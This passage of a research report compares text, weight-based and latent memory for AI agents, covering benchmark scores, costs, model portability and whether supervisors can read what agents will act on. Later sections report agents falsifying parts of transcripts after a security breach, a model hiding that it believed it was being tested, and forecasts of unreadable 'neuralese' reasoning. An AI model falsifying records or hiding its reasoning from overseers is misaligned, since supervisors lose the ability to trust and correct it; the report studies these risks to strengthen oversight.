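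Its vectors shorten the prompt but take up more disk space than the text. Each vector for Qwen3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so even at 4 bits per number, 15 vectors and their scaling factors take up about 35 kilobytes, while a passage of 128 tokens is roughly 570 bytes of text.

NextMem's vectors can also be used for search, but they retrieve relevant passages less accurately than ordinary embeddings. On LoCoMo, they put a relevant passage in the top five results for 43.8% of questions, compared with 80.1% for the embedding model BGE.

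### Every system tested on the two main benchmarks

Few weight or latent memories have published scores on LoCoMo or LongMemEval. The last column shows how text did in the same test.

| System | Kind | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Reader | Text in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' adapter | Weight | 46.9% | – | Qwen3.5 9B | 46.4% (all extracted facts) |
| RPMem | Weight | 17.0% | – | Qwen, 8–9B | 63.0% (full context) |
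| Metis-9B | Weight | 16.8% | – | Metis-9B | 63.0% (full context) |
| Locas | Weight | −19.8 F1, adversarial questions | – | Qwen3 4B | −25.4 F1 (full context) |
| DyPRAG | Weight | 1.9% | 8.0% | Qwen3 8B or its own model | 69.9% and 69.7% (right passages) |
| NextMem, read directly | Latent | 28.7% | 19.7% | Qwen3 8B | 69.9% and 69.7% (right passages) |
| NextMem, turned back into text | Latent | 54.1% | 54.0% | Qwen3 8B | 69.9% and 69.7% (right passages) |
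| ICAE | Latent | 54.1% | 49.7% | Its own model | 69.9% and 69.7% (right passages) |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Latent | 7.7% | 19.4% | Its own model | 69.9% and 69.7% (right passages) |

(DyPRAG generates an adapter from each passage, and DeepSeek-OCR turns the text into an image and encodes that.)

*Locas* (2026) adds small memory modules to a model and trains them as the model reads the conversation. Adversarial scores in the paper can be negative, so −19.8 is better than −25.4. With Qwen3 1.7B, Locas also scored an F1 of 34.1 on temporal questions, 5 points above another memory stored in weights.

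*Cache What Lasts* (2025) requires the model to shrink its KV cache to a fixed size before each question. Its upper reference point on LongMemEval-S, a full, uncompressed cache of 131,072 tokens, scored 49.4% overall and only 25.6% on questions that combine several sessions.

Only two of the systems matched or beat the text baseline in their own tests. Fang and colleagues' adapter tied with extracted facts, and Locas did better than full context on adversarial questions. Neither test included a leading text-memory system.

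The named reader models have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, partly because researchers can't load an adapter or a saved cache into a model they can only reach through a company's interface. Text memories work with any model, so their developers can test them with the strongest ones.

### Why 46.9% is not comparable with scores near 90%

SOMEM scored 88.96% on LoCoMo in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, but almost everything about that test differs from Fang and colleagues' test, including the questions. The SOMEM test, like those in *Chain-of-Memory* and most other papers, leaves out the adversarial category. Leaving it out raises the adapter's score from 46.9% to about 59%.

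SOMEM also used GPT-6 Luna as its reader, and that model scored 84.22% from the full conversation with no memory system. Qwen3.5 9B scored 39.1%, though probably without dates. Text memories also score lower with small readers. In *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), Qwen3 8B had an average F1 of 21.5 on LoCoMo from the full conversation and between 28 and 50 with seven text memory systems. These F1 figures aren't comparable with a judge's percentages. The judges also differ. GPT-4o mini, which marked SOMEM's answers, can be lenient with vague ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Fang and colleagues' systems no partial credit.

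*Memory in the LLM Era* allows a closer comparison because it also tested Qwen3.5 9B. With that reader, Zep scored 77.84% on the 1,540 answerable questions, about 19 points more than the adapter's weighted average of 59%. GPT-5.4 mini judged Zep's answers, so part of the gap may come from the judge. Fang and colleagues' best text baseline also reached only 59%, and the same caution applies to comparing it with Zep. If a good text memory can score close to 78% with this reader, the adapter only matched a weak text memory.

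## The case for keeping agent memory in text

The argument for text memory is that developers can let people read what an agent remembers without giving up much in return. It has four premises:

1. Text memory is accurate enough for the work that agents do.
2. Any extra cost is bearable.
3. The memory stays usable when a developer changes the model.
4. People who read the memory learn what the agent will act on.

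How much a developer gives up by choosing text memory depends on its accuracy, cost and durability. But supervisors gain little from that choice if reading the memory doesn't show them what the agent will do.

### Is text memory accurate enough?

The best text memories score about as high on LoCoMo as the errors in its answer key allow, and no weight or latent memory with a published score comes close. But researchers have mostly tested weight and latent memories with models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. The scores show that text works well, but they don't show that a latent memory built into a leading model would do worse.

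Carrying out tasks is a harder test than answering questions about the past. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) gave three text memories to a coding agent that ran on GPT-6 Luna. The agent attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real bugs in 12 Python projects, in an order that resembled ongoing development. MemGovern let the agent search a fixed collection of notes on past bug fixes. Mem0 extracted facts from the agent's conversation after each task. TencentDB Agent Memory added working principles and lists of stored skills to every model call. The study used two versions of Mem0 and ran each of the four memory set-ups four times, for a total of 8,000 attempts with memory.

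| Memory | Tasks solved | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.0045 |
| MemGovern | 73.4% | $0.0049 |
| Mem0 (two versions) | 72.7% and 72.8% | $0.0062 |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | $0.0178 |

None of the memories made a measurable difference. Even the four runs without memory ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. Xu and colleagues also cite VibeMemBench, another coding benchmark, where agents with memory did no better than the agent without it in 11 of 12 comparisons.

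The study didn't test latent memory, so these results don't favour it. A bug report also comes with the whole code repository, so the agent can often do without memories of earlier work, whereas a travel assistant can only know a user's rule about morning flights by remembering it. Text memory is accurate enough for recalling conversations, but whether it helps agents with long tasks is much less certain.

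### What a developer pays at writing and at reading

A developer pays when a model writes the memory and again whenever a model reads it. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, measured the input tokens that four systems used to build a memory of a 100,000-token conversation. Mem0 used 2 times the length of the conversation, MemU 9 times, EverMemOS 13 times and A-Mem 21 times. At $1 per million input tokens, the input would cost between $0.20 and $2.10, and any output would cost extra.

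Developers can largely avoid this drawback by keeping the original messages. Cai and colleagues' system, Threader, uses a small classifier to decide whether each new turn continues the current topic or starts a new one, then stores each segment unchanged. On LongMemEval, it outscored all seven systems they compared it with, including Mem0 and A-Mem.

The cost of reading depends on how much of the prompt the provider has cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price *p*, as they do for GPT-6 Astra, the memory's input cost per question is

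*p* (*s*/10 + *v*)

where *s* is the number of cached memory tokens and *v* is the number of tokens that change. At $10 per million tokens, a stable 30,000-token log costs 3 cents, the same as 3,000 tokens of freshly retrieved passages. Caching therefore favours memory files that change rarely or grow only at the end. An edit near the top forces the provider to process everything after it again, and someone who asks one question a week will probably find that the cache has expired.

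Falling prices also strengthen the case for text. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 240,000-token history that costs 24 cents to read would cost less than 2 cents a year later. Costs won't fall this much for an agent that always uses the newest and most expensive model.

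Cheaper computation also lowers the cost of training adapters and encoding latent memories. It doesn't change how many questions a latent memory must answer to repay its writing cost. If writing takes *W* extra tokens and saves *c* tokens per question, the break-even point is

*Wp* / *cp* = *W*/*c*

A 13-fold fall in price would leave the break-even point calculated earlier for Fang and colleagues' adapter at roughly 600 questions, compared with reading as much history as fits, because the price cancels out of the calculation. But the money saved on each later question would be one-thirteenth as much, so developers would have less reason to build and maintain a more complicated system. The case for latent memory would then depend more on speed, and on agents that consult their memory so often that even cheap tokens add up.

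Developers often have to switch to a newer model to benefit from falling prices. A memory that works only with the old model makes the switch harder.

### Changing the model without losing the memory

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* tested how well models use each other's notes. Three models each built a SOMEM memory of the LoCoMo conversations, and four models answered the 1,540 questions from each memory without rebuilding it. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

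| Reader | Notes by GPT-5.6 Luna | Notes by Gemini 3 Flash | Notes by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.34% | 91.95% | 92.01% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.79% | 91.17% | 92.86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.18% | 93.12% | 92.73% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 93.25% | 91.23% | 90.13% |

Gemini and DeepSeek did slightly worse with their own notes than with another model's. All the scores are close to LoCoMo's ceiling, which could hide some losses, and the readers could also consult the original messages. Instructions may transfer less well than facts, since the same skill file can help one model and hinder another.

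Latent memory can survive a change of model too. Zhao and colleagues designed RPMem so that the stored numbers don't depend on the model that answers. To change models, they keep the encoder, the gate and each user's memory, and train only a new decoder. They moved an encoder trained with Qwen3 8B to four other models. The resulting systems averaged 89.64% on the preference benchmark PERMA, compared with 75.97% when the whole system was trained from scratch for the new model with the same training budget.

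They also changed models partway through a user's history. RPMem scored 91.20% on one version of PERMA when it used Qwen3 8B throughout. Switching from 4B to 8B gave 85.37%, about 6 points lower, and switching from 8B to 4B gave 76.02%.

Text is still more portable than latent memory, though latent memory is no longer tied to one model. A company that runs its own models could afford to train a decoder for a new model, because one decoder serves every user. But the company needs access to the new model's weights and has to keep the old encoder to process new sessions. A user who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini can take a page of text along, but could take an RPMem memory only if Google trained a decoder for it.

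### Does stored text determine what the agent does?

A supervisor might open a travel assistant's memory and find the line "Never book her on a morning flight". The supervisor can predict the assistant's behavior from that line only if the program puts it in the prompt and the model follows it.

Agents often fail to retrieve a stored fact when a request depends on it but doesn't mention it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested this after 38 sessions of other material. Most systems could still state the fact almost every time when asked directly, but with indirect requests, the fact reached the prompt in only 0.8–5.6% of runs with one embedding model and 2.4–12.0% with another. One system correctly recalled a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. A supervisor who checked the memory by asking about allergies would have been wrongly reassured. To learn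 what the agent worked from, supervisors need a log of each prompt as well as the stored memory.

Xu and colleagues studied the second step in their coding runs. A judging model compared each memory with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. The model counted a memory as used if the agent acted on it, mentioned it or used it to open a fuller version. A program checked that the model had read the steps it cited.

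Depending on the system, an average of 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant. The agent left 51–80% of the relevant entries unused. Of the 714 entries it acted on, the judge found that 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and it couldn't determine the effect of the other 213. Someone who read only the delivered entries would therefore have greatly overestimated their influence. However, the judge could recognise only influence that left a trace in the transcript, so some of the "unused" entries may have had an effect.

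A more direct test is to change the notes and see what happens. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from RPMem's, ran this test on four agent designs in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. The agents had raw records of past attempts, condensed lessons from them, or both. The researchers shuffled the steps in the records, corrupted the lessons, swapped in material from unrelated tasks, or replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols.

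Agents usually got much worse when their raw records were damaged, but damaging their lessons usually made little difference. This pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and for Gemini 3 Pro. The oddest result came from ReasoningBank, an agent that has only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols barely mattered. The lessons helped, but apparently not because of their content, so a supervisor who quoted them to explain the agent's success would have been wrong.

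Part of the reason is that many of the lessons were vague. The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, and found that the lessons contributed little and the current attempt contributed the most. On tasks the model could do from general knowledge, even the raw records hardly mattered.

These findings apply to advice more than to facts. A model can ignore a lesson about checking a page carefully and still succeed, but it can't guess that a user lives in Porto. Reading the memory therefore tells us more about an agent that stores personal facts than about one that stores general lessons.

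### Notes with more influence than they seem to have

Some memories affect an agent more than a reader would expect. In a case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the memory records that a user generally prefers a model called Atlas because it is familiar and quick to set up. When asked to choose a model for summarising financial reports, the agent acknowledges that a rival, Boreal, has better numbers but still recommends Atlas. A supervisor might reasonably have read the note about Atlas as background, but the agent let it decide the recommendation. Outdated memories can also sway an answer even after the agent has recognised the newer one.

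Entries can also have an effect together that none has alone. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* varied the number of stored examples in which the word "Tuesday" went with doubling a number. With one to eight examples, the agent correctly answered 50 to a new problem, but with 12 or more it answered 100. Someone who checked the entries one at a time could approve all of them and miss the false rule.

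Experiments can reveal effects of a note that are not apparent from reading it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes a method that compares a helpful note, a plausible but wrong one, and a note about a different task on the same website. The agent sees the note only at its first decision, at every decision, or only after its first few actions. Researchers check whether the note changes an action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers. A developer can run such a test on a text memory by editing a sentence, but it is hard to change one fact in an adapter without changing anything else.

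### What a reader can't see in a summary

A summary that turns "never" into "prefers" misleads the supervisor as well as the agent. Omissions are harder to notice, because a list of facts can look tidier as it becomes less complete. Cai and colleagues joined LongMemEval sessions into longer ones and had Mem0 extract facts from them. As the sessions got longer, Mem0 stored fewer facts, lost more of the evidence and answered fewer questions correctly.

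Repeated rewriting adds to the problem. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) write that errors accumulate when each version of a memory becomes the source for the next. They call the gradual distortion of facts "semantic drift" and recommend checking every change for consistency before the agent stores it. Their framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often such checks would catch an error.

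SOMEM has an optional check of this kind. After writing a memory, the system tests it with a factual question about the new conversation and repairs it if the answer is missing. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* acknowledges that neither this test nor SOMEM's citation check guarantees that the notes are correct or complete. A reader can at least compare a note with the message it cites, which is a strong reason to keep the original messages.

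### Will anyone read it?

Keeping everything creates more text than people can read. A user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces about 11 million tokens a year, or more than 27,000 pages at Anthropic's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. How often people inspect even short memory files is largely unknown, and TIME judged that most users of Meta's Muse probably don't know they can.

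Agents rely much more on raw records than on condensed lessons, whose content they often ignore. This makes oversight harder, because a person can read a page of lessons, but raw records soon become too long to read. Supervisors will have to search the records for particular topics, read samples, or have another model read them. The coding study shows that the last option is practical, since a model traced thousands of individual memories through an agent's actions. It could do this because each memory was text with a known place in the prompt.

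Agents may also write records that outsiders misread, even without intending to deceive. A note such as "usual rule for flights" makes sense to an agent that has the earlier conversation, but not to a supervisor who doesn't. The closest evidence of deliberate tampering comes from transcripts rather than memory notes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that agents involved in a July 2026 security breach had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the evaluator examined. An agent that can edit its memory could falsify its notes too, so developers should keep a copy of the original records that the agent can't change.

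### Tools that turn internal activity into words

Text loses some of its advantage if people can translate latent memory into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a pair of models to translate activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

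The descriptions became more informative during training and revealed details the model had inferred about users, such as occupation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A text memory would have revealed that belief only if the model had written it down.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. The researchers applied the method to activations from a running model, not to memories saved between sessions. It might work on a store of vectors, or on the activations a model produces after loading an adapter, but someone would have to test that.

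Anthropic's interpretability team is moving towards tools that translate a model's activations into text, because fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reports that this translation is tractable and that Anthropic uses such tools in its production monitors, but it cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

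A text memory contains the exact words the model receives, while a translation of a latent memory is another model's estimate of what the numbers mean. If the translation reads "prefers afternoon flights", a supervisor can't be sure whether the memory or the translator lost the word "never". Translation tools may be most useful alongside text memory, because they could show whether a model is attending to a note in its prompt.

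### The forecast that unreadable memory will win

Some researchers expect vectors of numbers to replace text because models already compute with vectors. The survey *The Latent Space* argues that many words in a chain of reasoning serve grammar and continuity rather than meaning, that turning a model's internal state into a word loses detail, and that producing words one at a time is slow. On this view, text is a bottleneck and vectors suit models better. The survey accepts that people can't read vectors directly.

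*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI systems helping a fictional company develop "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. This lets a model pass its internal state back to itself instead of writing its thoughts as text. It compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, while the state that passes between a model's layers consists of thousands of numbers. In the scenario, researchers who want to know what the model is thinking have to ask it for a summary or use limited interpretability tools.

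The paper suggested that companies hadn't yet adopted the method because it makes training less efficient, and predicted that better techniques would change that by April 2027, which is still four months away. The memory products whose workings are public still rely on text that people can open, though unreleased systems may differ.

However, the way models reason appears to be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding shows that a company has adopted neuralese or replaced its text memory. But if more of the reasoning is hidden, a supervisor can read everything an agent has recorded and still not know how the agent will use it.

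The bandwidth argument is also stronger for a half-finished plan than for a fact that reached the assistant as a sentence, because the plan may lose a great deal when a model puts it into words. A company could therefore adopt neuralese for reasoning and keep text for the facts that users want to check.

The scenario also allows for another outcome, in which models learn to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to interpret. If an agent kept its notes in such a language, they would still be text files, but a supervisor could read every one without understanding them.
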